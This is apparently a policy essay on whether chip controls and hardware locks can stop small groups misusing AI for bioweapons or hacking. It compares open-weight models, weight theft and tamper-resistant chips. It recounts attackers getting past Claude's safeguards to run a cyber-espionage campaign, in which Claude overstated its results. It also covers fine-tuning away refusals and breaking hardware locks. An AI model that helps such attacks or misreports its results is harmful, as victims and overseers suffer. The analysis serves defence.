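Buterin was replying to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He argues that even a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter such an AI, because it would already be powerful and have much to lose. A small group willing to die would be harder to deter. But it would also be far weaker than a superintelligence, so defences that only partly worked against the AI might stop the group completely.

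### Controls that buy time

Some people who favour chip controls agree that defence will matter more in the long run. They expect training methods to become more efficient and ordinary computers to become faster, until people can train dangerous models at home. Controls on data centres would then achieve little, and monitoring every home computer would be impractical and invasive. But governments and large companies would still have better AI than criminals, and could use it to find and stop attacks. These supporters therefore see chip controls as a way to allow time to build defensive AI, which they consider the only lasting protection.

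AI systems might fight one another too quickly for people to supervise them, which is not a very comforting prospect. A lead in AI is also more useful against some attacks than others. A defender with a better model can often find a software flaw before a hacker does. Designing a pathogen is closer to passing a fixed threshold. Once an attacker's model is good enough to help with the design, a government's lead helps, even if its model is ten times better, only if it has used that lead to build sensors, filters and vaccines.

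The extra time that controls provide is therefore valuable only if people use it to strengthen defences. Buterin thinks one or two years in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a century of complacency. That may be true of research, but installing air filters in a country's schools and offices takes builders and money as well as urgency.

### How much AI helps novices

The strongest evidence that people exaggerate the threat comes from a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt a series of biological procedures, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. AI gave no visible advantage on completion, the measure that would matter most to an attacker.

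These percentages match four successes among 77 people and five among 76, so one different result could have made the two rates almost equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that AI increased novices' chances tenfold, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Doubling even a low success rate could make many more people capable of an attack.

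The internet group's result is also less reassuring than it first appears, because about one novice in 15 finished without AI. This suggests that a lack of training does not stop everyone. However, completing a practice sequence in a laboratory is far from making a weapon, which also requires materials, secrecy and a means of spreading it.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and later models are considerably stronger. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

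These findings are compatible because they concern different people. Hong and colleagues tested novices, who resemble the members of most small groups. Anthropic's statement is about attackers with money, equipment and probably expert staff, and most such attackers would work for states. A few small groups fall between the two. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had money and trained scientists, so Anthropic's warning is more relevant to such a group than the trial is.

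Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026. The evidence on mid-2025 models reasonably supports the claim that AI gives novices little practical help in the laboratory, but it is a weak basis for predicting what later models will do. The trial also covered only biology, so it provides no evidence about hacking, where a novice may need no laboratory skills.

### "Is it Actually a Deal?"

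Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but reject the proposed controls. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, published in July 2026, examines Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China. It praises the plan's demand that the public know how companies train AI, but argues that the deal lacks an essential part, a way for the two governments to decide what to prohibit. The plan does explain how they would see each other's computing and how each could destroy the other's AI chips.

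The scenario that accompanies the plan includes a dispute in 2031 over AI systems that keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider them acceptable and American regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban. The critique objects that international agreements are supposed to replace such confrontations with a procedure. It also doubts that the threat of mutual destruction would be as stable as nuclear deterrence, because radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about what they are seeing.

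Another objection is that China might not want the deal. The critique puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. A confident rising power might not accept such intrusive rules to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect.

The privacy complaint bears most directly on open computers. Plan A would prohibit new advanced open-weight models, so people would have to use AI on chips that governments could monitor. Some use would have "zero data retention", meaning the provider would keep no record of questions or answers. But the plan would fully guarantee this for at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion without any such protection. *Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer, since the plan's supporters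 expect businesses and politicians to rely on AI for nearly everything.

In the discussion below the critique, one reader replied that the US government could already, in theory, monitor hosted models, and that few people run their own. The critic answered that open-weight models also let smaller companies offer private services on their own servers. Like strong encryption, a private option protects even people who rarely use it, because they can switch to it if they need to, and its ordinary users make switching less suspicious.

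One of the scenario's co-authors conceded that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with much more unrecorded use. A reader expected terrorists to engineer pandemics if the ban were dropped. The scenario's team replied that this would probably happen eventually, but that the defences described in the scenario might prevent the worst outcomes. This is a considerable concession from supporters of controls, because their own plan might be able to rely on defence against the attacks that worry people most.

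### Attacks that outrun defences

People who want controls reply, with good reason, that some attacks may be too fast or too destructive for any defence. No air filter or software update would protect a city from the home-made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagined. Buterin himself says his arguments about disease do not cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones) or killer drones the size of mosquitoes, although he thinks defences against both are possible.

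Even an ordinary pathogen can spread faster than manufacturers can produce a vaccine. If infections double every three days, 1,000 cases become about a million in a month. *d/acc* begins with an imaginary outbreak in 2042 in which instructions for making a vaccine arrive within weeks, but factories or hospitals would still have to produce it. Most of the protection would have to come from equipment that people had installed before the outbreak. If this equipment reduced transmission enough, cases would double more slowly or decline, and the vaccine might arrive in time.

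Controls on chips also need far fewer people to cooperate, because they depend on a small number of chip factories, whereas clean air would require changes to many millions of buildings. A country could spend a great deal fitting filters in half its buildings and still suffer a severe pandemic. But controls on AI chips would not stop an attacker who didn't need the chips, while filters would work against any airborne germ, whoever released it.

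Buterin would combine hardware controls with stronger defences. *My response to AI 2027* says that a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow dangerous AI, provided that armed forces are not exempt. But he would exclude consumer computers, and he opposes "spy chips or kill switches" in laptops. He would restrict the companies that train the largest models and let people run smaller ones at home. Defences would then have to limit the harm a small group could do with those smaller models.

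## Which routes to misuse the controls would close, and for how long

The amount of harm that defences would have to absorb depends on which models a small group can use. The group could misuse a hosted model, run an open-weight model, steal a closed model's weights, rely on a member who works for a developer, or train its own model.

| Route | What signed-code chips do | What an AI inspector adds | What stays open |
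|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing a hosted model | Keep the provider's filter attached | Spots suspicious requests | Requests that look legitimate |
| Running an open-weight model | Refuse unlisted models, if the chips have the lock | Can watch use on rented chips | Older chips and consumer hardware |
| Stealing weights | Make encrypted weights useless elsewhere | Looks for unusual transfers | Any readable copy that gets out |
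| Using access inside a developer | Require several people to approve a change | Reviews code and staff use | Staff who work together |
| Training a model | Stop large runs without a licence | Checks what a declared run is doing | Small runs, which achieve more each year |

The table assumes that the locks and inspectors work as designed, and that nobody defeats a lock by tampering with the chip.

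### Misusing a hosted model

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about attackers it called GTG-1002. They used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

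Anthropic said it had high confidence that GTG-1002 was sponsored by the Chinese state, but its report gave outsiders little technical evidence with which to check this. If Anthropic was right, GTG-1002 was not a small group in the sense used here. The case is still relevant to small groups because the model supplied most of the labour. The same help would be more useful to a small group, which usually can't hire more hackers as a state can.

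Signed-code hardware would have made no difference, because the attackers used an approved model on its provider's own chips and got past its safeguards. Anthropic's monitoring caught them, and over the next ten days the company traced the operation, closed accounts and warned victims, but by then some of the break-ins had happened. A faster inspector might have prevented more break-ins, although it would have had to distinguish the attackers from security firms that test their clients' networks using similar methods.

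A group that one provider bans can try another. Suppose five providers offer good enough models, and each independently catches 90% of such groups. A group that tries all five has a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance of finding at least one that misses it. If the first provider to catch the group warned the others, and the group could not return under another name, its chance would fall to 10%, because it would have to get past the first provider it tried. Sharing warnings could therefore help more than a moderately better inspector. But every provider would need to know who its customers are, and an innocent person wrongly flagged by one would be flagged by all the others.

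### Running an open-weight model

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Export controls can still help, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints, as Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

Open-weight models also lag closed ones by only months. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Astral Codex Ten expected open models to match Claude Fable and Mythos in 6–12 months if trends held. Developers can tune their models to do well on popular tests, so the lag in practical usefulness may be longer than the lag in scores. Even so, these figures suggest that a provider's safeguards keep a new ability from a determined small group for less than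 a year. After that, the group can get a similar ability from a model that no provider is watching.

The larger of the two models that Asad and Grunseid tested is open-weight and has 397 billion parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the best gaming cards have 32.

| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them | Gaming cards needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
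| 2 bytes | 794 GB | 10 | 25 |
| 1 byte | 397 GB | 5 | 13 |
| Half a byte | 199 GB | 3 | 7 |

These figures are minimums, because a working system also needs memory for the conversation. Storing each parameter in half a byte makes the answers somewhat worse, but four H100s would be enough to run that version. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, they would cost less than $300 a day. Eight gaming cards would run the same version more slowly. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer for about $10,000 with 512 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the one-byte version.

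A lock on data-centre chips alone would therefore still let people with ordinary savings run open-weight models on gaming cards. Habryka's $1,000 rule would cover those cards too.

The controls could prevent a good deal of misuse on rented chips. The chips would accept only a listed model with its filter attached, and an AI inspector could run beside it. The cloud company could also check who was renting. According to Astral Codex Ten, US rules adopted in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China require chipmakers to carry out bank-style identity checks on their customers and to prove that those customers check their own customers. If every country applied such rules to cloud companies, a small group would have trouble renting chips anonymously.

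Chips that the group owns are harder to control because most AI chips now in use would have no such lock. If 20 million unlocked chips exist when locked ones go on sale, and the total stock then doubles every year, unlocked chips would make up only an eighth of the stock after three years. But there would still be 20 million of them, far more than the four the group needs.

AI chips eventually wear out. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its Plan A believed that they mostly break after about five years of use. That would be a serious problem for a secret project running its chips day and night, but a group that needed them for only a few weeks could store a second-hand server unused for much longer.

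### Stealing the weights

Closed models are worth stealing because they are more capable than open-weight ones. A small group is unlikely to break into a well-defended data centre itself, but it could buy weights from someone who had, or wait for a leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its Llama model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights publicly, which in effect made it an open-weight model.

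Encrypting the weights for particular chips is the most useful hardware protection against the use of stolen weights. A list of permitted models is less useful, because a stolen copy of an approved model has the same digest as the original, and a chip that checked only the digest would accept it. The authority would also have to specify who may run each model, or the chip would have to require the complete package, including the filter. With the second approach, thieves would get little more than a paying customer gets, since the model would still refuse dangerous requests, but they could keep trying to get past the refusals without anyone closing their account.

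Developers can also make the weights slow to copy. Scott Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes data centres whose connections are so limited that sending a model out would take decades, and whose guards search people for USB drives. These measures are meant to stop an AI system from escaping, but they would also hinder a thief. For 794 gigabytes to take 20 years to send, the connection could carry only about 10 kilobits a second, less than a 1990s home modem.

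Such a slow connection might suit a research site, but it would not support a commercial service. A chat service with 10 million conversations a day, each with 1,000 tokens of answers at about four bytes a token, sends out 40 gigabytes a day. A connection just fast enough for that traffic could carry the weights out in 20 days. An AI inspector would therefore have to check that the data leaving the building was answers to users. This is easier than judging users' intentions, because the inspector only has to recognise traffic that doesn't belong.

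### Using access inside a developer

An employee may not need to steal anything to misuse a model, because developers test versions that lack the usual safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and some of their staff can lawfully use those versions.

Far fewer people have this access than can open an account. If 2,000 employees had it, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one attempt would be about 0.2%, compared with 63% for a million outsiders. Even if employees were ten times as likely to try, it would be 2%. But an employee would get much more help from an unrestricted model than a customer gets from a filtered one, and could leak the weights to everyone else. A group might also recruit or blackmail an employee who would never have acted alone.

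Signed code would let a company require two or three people to approve any program that handles the weights, so that one person could not quietly remove a filter. This would work better for the finished product than for research, where programs change constantly. An AI inspector could review those changes and monitor how staff use the models, but it would have trouble telling what was suspicious, because safety testers ask dangerous questions as part of their job. People who control the signing keys or the inspector's settings pose a greater danger, since they could approve their own changes.

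### Training a model

Training a frontier model from scratch is far beyond a small group's means, but the group could modify an existing one. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training the 397-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of new text would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The example licence described earlier, which allows one H100 to run for a week, covers more than twice that. The group would need several chips to hold the model, but it would use only a small part of their combined allowance.

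Such training can weaken a model's refusals or give it specialised knowledge. A licence that counted operations would not distinguish this training from ordinary business use, but a list of permitted models would keep the resulting model off any locked chip.

Hardware controls are much stronger against training from scratch, because the number of chips involved is hard to disguise. The main uncertainties for this route are how many of the world's chips the controls would miss and how many chips a dangerous training run will need in future.

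### How many chips Plan A would find

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is the most detailed attempt to deal with nearly all AI chips. In this scenario, by Larsen, Dean and their co-authors, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040*, the July 2026 post that launched it, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

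In the scenario, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which comes from only a few factories. The factories may sell only to licensed customers, who need further permission to resell. Inspectors then look for the chips that companies have already bought. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are as big as small cities and use the output of entire power plants. Inspectors find most of the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

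*Introducing Plan A* estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries would move those chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country could send auditors. Monitoring equipment, which engineers would need one or two years to get ready, would show both countries what the chips were doing. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely. In a podcast summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. They put the initial cost of the verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and say it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

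As a worst case, Plan A assumes that a government has hidden the missing 1.5% and is using it to train a military AI. By its calculation, such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because everyone else would have far more computing power.

That is reassuring about a rival state, but a small group doesn't need to outpace anyone, and it can run an existing model on one server. If the world had 20 million AI chips and inspectors missed 1.5% of them, the missed chips would number 300,000, enough to fill 37,500 eight-chip servers. Most would probably belong to governments or companies with no wish to share them, but some would be chips that had been lost, stolen or quietly resold.

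Under Plan A, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search people's computers for old ones. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ban might restrict freedom less than it seems to, because the latest open-weight models cost $100 million or more to train, and companies may not want to give models away if that rises to $10 billion. Instead of releasing weights, companies would have to publish the research behind each model, so that others with enough chips could build something similar.

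The ban's starting date would matter a great deal. If the lag stayed at about four months, the last open-weight models of 2030 would match closed models from a few months earlier. In the paper's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not intervened, so the last freely available models could be extremely capable. A ban that began in 2028 and covered most developers might protect people better than a complete ban in 2030, as long as the developers it missed were well behind the leaders.

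### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI, the institute whose proposed treaty Gloria Z used in her calculation, would stop much sooner. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A frontier run on 100,000 H100s for 13 weeks, at 40% of their top speed, takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the limit.

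The treaty would also prohibit clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A private cluster of that size would be legal, and at full speed it would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ in about two years.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Only in inspected data centres, under a limit that the two countries raise together | None above 10²⁴ operations |
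| Chips outside inspected sites | As few as possible, with an estimated 1.5% missing | Clusters of up to 16 H100s or the equivalent |
| AI research | Companies publish it | Governments restrict work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
| Current models | People keep using them | People keep using them |
| Duration | Until about 2040 | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |

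Neither plan would stop a small group from using a model that is already public. Five copies of the compressed 397-billion-parameter model fit within MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would mainly check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. That check would not distinguish a group asking an old model for help with an attack from anyone else running one. Scher and colleagues designed the treaty mainly to prevent an AI takeover, though they expect a halt to reduce misuse as well. It would do so by preventing the development of more dangerous models.

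Their ban would also end the supply of large open-weight models as soon as it took effect, several years earlier than Plan A's ban would. This may be the most valuable difference between the two for limiting misuse by small groups.

### How better algorithms erode a limit

Any limit on the number of chips weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If algorithms become g times as efficient every year, a task that needs N chips today will need N/gᵗ chips after t years. The table starts with a task that needs 1,000 chips and holds the length of the training run fixed.

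| Yearly improvement | Chips after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 556 | 309 | 171 | 7.0 years |
| 3 times | 333 | 111 | 37 | 3.8 years |
| 6 times | 167 | 28 | 5 | 2.3 years |

If the number of chips needed for a task falls by a factor of three each year, a task that initially needs 100,000 chips will need only 16 after about eight years, or after about five years if the factor is six.

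The rate of algorithmic progress is not well known. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The paper measured how well models predicted text, not how much they could help an attacker.

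The cost of using a model has fallen even faster. The price per token drops by about 98% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten, though cheaper chips and competition between providers contribute to this along with better algorithms. The price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, according to the same essay. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the cost of a $100 million training run would fall to $500,000, the price of MIRI's 16 chips, in less than four years. The developers' data and failed experiments would cost extra, but a group copying a published method could avoid some of that expense.

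Efficiency gains would also bring training on ordinary devices within range. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would now take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The lower figure is 350 million of around 7 billion devices, which nobody could enlist in secret. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the same model would need about 13 million devices after three years. If it improved sixfold each year, the model would need only 1.6 million. Criminals have controlled networks of millions of hijacked computers, but training on them would still be very difficult because the machines would have to exchange far more data than they do to send spam.

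The proposal also addresses growth in the number of devices. According to Astral Codex Ten, it suggests that if production were heading for about twice today's level, governments could cap it and let companies trade permits, or make manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, that doubling would come in the mid-2030s. But if algorithms improve threefold each year, less than eight months of progress has the same effect as doubling the number of devices in the world. A limit on production would therefore do little by itself. A redesign might work for longer, although a chip that could no longer train models might still run them.

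This erosion would continue during a pause in AI development. Under Plan A, frontier development stops in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resumes in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during such a pause even if everyone complies, so a secret project would reach the paused frontier sooner. Better algorithms would speed it up further. If a model at that frontier took 100,000 chips to train in 2035, threefold annual improvement would reduce the number to about 410 by 2040, and sixfold annual improvement would reduce it to 13. A rich small group could buy 13 chips, though few small groups could afford 410.

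*Introducing Plan A* explains that once people can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, the two governments can no longer verify their deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The plan is therefore to achieve the deal's purpose within a decade or two.

### Whether research would slow down

These calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate after governments had restricted the chips. Supporters of the restrictions doubt this. Past progress came while companies were rapidly increasing their spending on researchers, chips and experiments, so the measured rates may be a poor guide to progress after that spending stopped. This is why Habryka expects preventing industrial investment would probably be enough to keep superintelligence off laptops.

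A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could by themselves gain 15–30 years in many scenarios. A task that takes 100,000 chips today would still need more than 16 after 15 years only if algorithms improved by at most 1.8 times a year. For 30 years, the limit is about 1.3 times a year. A rate of 1.8 is at the slow end of what Ho and colleagues measured during a boom, so 15 years seems quite possible if investment collapsed, but 30 years would require a much greater slowdown.

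Another commenter claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. If so, many improvements found in giant data centres would be of little use to someone with 16 chips, and few new ones would appear if the data centres closed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives some reason for caution. Google researchers trained the models in the 2017 paper that introduced it on a single machine with eight chips. However, they worked for one of the world's richest technology companies, and it took years of much larger experiments to show how powerful the design was. A small laboratory might find the next such idea without being able to turn it into a dangerous model.

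Plan A makes this problem harder to solve by requiring companies to publish their research. It expects publication to weaken the race for new algorithms, since nobody could profit from keeping a discovery secret, and it would steer companies towards using more chips instead. A participant in the discussion reported that Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, had since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another participant thought that regulators could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress. At half speed, the number of chips needed for a task would fall from 1,000 to 16 in 7.5 years instead of 3.8. He would rather destroy the machines that make advanced chips, because governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas, and he estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10–20 years.

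One critic wanted to go further and let only researchers with security clearances learn about advanced methods, much as the United States has restricted military radar technology since the Second World War. The AI Futures Project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. The critic has the stronger case on misuse by small groups, since published methods help everyone, including people with a few unlocked chips. MIRI's draft takes an approach similar to the critic's, and Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

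Published research could also make old open-weight models more dangerous. A commenter objected that Plan A relies on new techniques not working on models that people have already downloaded. If a method published in 2033 greatly improved a model from 2029, anyone with a copy could apply it at home, and the ban on new open-weight models would not stop them. Some such techniques already exist, such as giving a model better tools or letting it reason for longer. Slower research would delay further improvements, but people could still apply them to the downloaded models once they were discovered.

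## Whether the lock holds against someone who owns the chip

A lock that accepted only approved code and weights would keep improved versions of old models off any chip that had it, until somebody broke the lock. The lock has to work against the chip's owner, whereas most computer security protects an owner from outsiders, who usually work at a distance and have to hurry before someone notices them. An owner can study the chip in private for a year, ruin a few copies and buy more, while the designers can't change circuits that have already left the factory.

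Security specialists still cite a rule that Scott Culp of Microsoft wrote in 2000: if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to your computer, it is no longer your computer. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog post by a practitioner who builds related products, argues that the rule still applies to newer chips. The post also describes hardware protection that works well, such as the YubiKey, a small device that stores a login key. A YubiKey's owner wants the key to stay secret and has no reason to attack the device, whereas the owner of a signed-code chip may have a strong reason to attack it.

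Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers into companies, well-funded groups without state backing, and states. Companies would mostly look for flaws in the firmware or disguise their workloads. Well-funded groups could also physically attack a few chips, using equipment that anyone can buy. Ansari assumes these groups have more money than most small groups do, though Aum Shinrikyo would have had enough. O'Gara and colleagues add that equipment for imaging and altering chips is getting cheaper, so a lock that is too expensive to break today may become affordable to break before the chip wears out.

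### Opening one chip or opening them all

The damage from a broken lock depends mostly on whether the next attacker has to repeat the work. In a class break, someone finds a mistake in the design or obtains a secret that all the devices share, and everyone else can reuse the result, often by downloading a program. In a per-device break, the attacker needs tools, skill and time for each chip.

Suppose that a specialist needs one week to open a chip, and that half of all attempts ruin the chip. These invented figures show how differently a break that must be repeated on each chip affects training a model and running one.

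| Purpose | Working chips needed | Average attempts | Specialist's time | Cost of ruined chips at $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a compressed open-weight model | 4 | 8 | 8 weeks | $160,000 |
| Running a larger model on one server | 8 | 16 | 16 weeks | $320,000 |
| Training a frontier model | 100,000 | 200,000 | about 3,800 years | $4 billion |

Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to alter thousands of chips one by one. A lock with no class break would therefore be a strong barrier to secret training, but it would only delay a group that wanted to run a finished model by a few months and ruin some of its hardware. With a class break, opening 100,000 chips would take little more skill than opening four, so the lock would no longer be a stronger barrier to training than to running a model.

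A small group might not need its own specialist either, because a workshop could open its chips. At the rate in the table, a workshop with ten specialists would open about 260 chips a year, enough for 65 groups with four chips each. Such workshops are plausible. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those workers were altering expensive hardware in bulk for paying customers, though they were not defeating a security lock.

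Breaking into a single chip can also have effects far beyond that chip. If a developer relies on chips to keep a model's weights secret, an attacker who extracts a readable copy from one chip can give it to everybody. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn of a similar weakness in designs that depend on secret firmware, since one employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy that unlocked every device.

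*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks across each chip to make per-device breaks much more expensive. According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for defences against physical attack. Even blocks ten times larger would take up only about 5% of the chip. But if all the blocks share a design, they also share its mistakes, so the repetition gives little protection against a class break.

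Ansari concludes that, for companies and private groups, a lock needs only to make evasion more expensive than compliance. That standard is sensible for a company that could apply for a licence. A group planning mass murder can't comply, so it will compare the cost of breaking a locked chip with the cost of other ways to run the model. While millions of unlocked chips and gaming cards remain in use, it will probably buy those.

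### What happened to earlier locks

Nobody has tried to enforce a list of approved programs on AI chips, so the best evidence comes from consumer devices whose owners wanted to run unapproved software.

| Lock | How long it held | Whether the break spread |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code of iPhones released from 2011 to 2017 | About two to eight years, depending on the model | To every phone with the affected chips |
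| Nintendo Switch | About 13 months | To every console sold up to then |
| PlayStation 3 | About four years | To all the consoles then in use |
| Xbox One | More than ten years | No public break of its game protection in that time |
| Nvidia's first limit on cryptocurrency mining | About three weeks | To anyone who downloaded one file |

In the iPhone and the Switch, the flaw was in code that Apple and Nintendo had made unchangeable. Secure boot depends on this code, and making it permanent protects it from attackers but also prevents repairs. Nintendo had sold more than 17 million consoles by the end of March 2018, weeks before researchers published the flaw, and could fix it only in consoles it had not yet made.

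The Xbox One shows that a maker can do much better. Microsoft designed the console assuming that its owner would attack it. It also let owners switch the console to a mode for running their own programs, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack it. A lock on AI chips could use both ideas, but a mode that runs any program would defeat the lock's purpose unless that mode were too slow for dangerous models.

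Consoles probably attract more amateur attackers than AI chips would, because millions of people own a console and an AI chip costs $40,000. But the reward for breaking a console is free games, and states and criminals would have much stronger reasons to break into AI chips. If their methods leaked, a small group could use them.

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent, since the leading designer of AI chips was trying to control what customers computed. Nvidia introduced the limit in February 2021, then released a test version of its software that accidentally removed it from some cards. It strengthened the limit on later cards, but by May 2022 a mining company was offering software that removed it from most of them. Petrie's simpler licensing scheme would also depend on Nvidia never publishing the wrong file by mistake.

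Signing keys have leaked too. In early 2022 thieves broke into Nvidia and published two of its certificates for signing Windows software, along with the keys, and criminals soon used them to make malicious programs look genuine. In 2023 another gang published keys from the computer maker MSI, including some that protect the start-up of its laptops. No one has reported that either theft exposed the keys to AI chips. But both victims were experienced hardware companies, and a leaked key is a class break that needs no flaw in the chip. Rollback protection would not help, because whoever has the key can sign a program with any version number. Chips that accept only one permanent public key would keep running programs signed by the thief.

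### What enclaves promise

Enclave makers don't claim to keep out a determined owner. Intel and AMD, which make most server processors, exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their security promises, and Ansari reports that the field generally does the same. Ansari also quotes a RAND study, which found that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In 2025 academic researchers published several physical attacks, including one called TEE.Fail, that defeated enclaves in current server processors.

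This is a serious problem for proposals that use an enclave to control the chip's owner. An owner who could falsify a chip's attestation would receive the key to a developer's encrypted model without running the approved package. In the blog post, the practitioner accepts that cloud enclaves can support narrow claims, such as that a certain program issued a certain certificate, but rejects the idea that enclaves protect data from whoever operates the machine.

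Enclaves are more useful against a small group that rents its chips than against one that owns them, because a renter never touches the hardware. The cloud company could tamper with it, but would risk losing its customers and its licence. If the company is honest, the enclave has to resist only software attacks, which is much closer to what its makers promise.

### Making chips harder to open

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protection against physical attack. Tamper-resistant protection makes an attack more expensive, tamper-evident protection lets an inspector see that an attack happened, and tamper-respondent protection reacts to the attack, for instance by deleting keys.

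Tamper-evident seals have the longest record. Inspectors of nuclear materials use them together with round-the-clock cameras, and Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt both to data centres fairly simply. People have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but it would be difficult to do this to a large share of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing. Seals work against states and companies that let inspectors in, but not against a small group with a hidden server, because no inspector would see the broken seal.

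An enclosure that reacts to intrusion doesn't need an inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats wiping the chip's secrets as the standard response and destroying the chip as optional. Against small groups, destroying the chip is essential, because wiping the secrets only protects a model that the chip keeps encrypted. An open-weight model needs no secret key, so the attacker could run it on any chip that still worked.

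Companies already sell enclosures of this kind for cryptographic equipment. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. If only states can open them, the enclosures would stop nearly all small groups.

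These enclosures are hard to adapt to AI chips. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians also need to repair servers, but opening the case would set off the protection. O'Gara and colleagues reported that engineers had not extensively tested existing methods on chips of this kind.

False alarms would also be expensive. If vibration or a faulty sensor destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose $4 million worth of chips a year. A large company could tolerate that, but a university might lose a whole server to one false alarm if the server's chips shared an enclosure. Less sensitive sensors would reduce these losses but make tampering easier.

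Formal verification addresses flaws in the firmware by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In *flexHEG*, a talk about hardware guarantees, Dalrymple (2025) argues that a project run from 2013 to 2017 by DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. In one of the project's tests, hired hackers who already had access to part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system failed to take over its flight controls. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have verified some of its chips' security code in a similar way.

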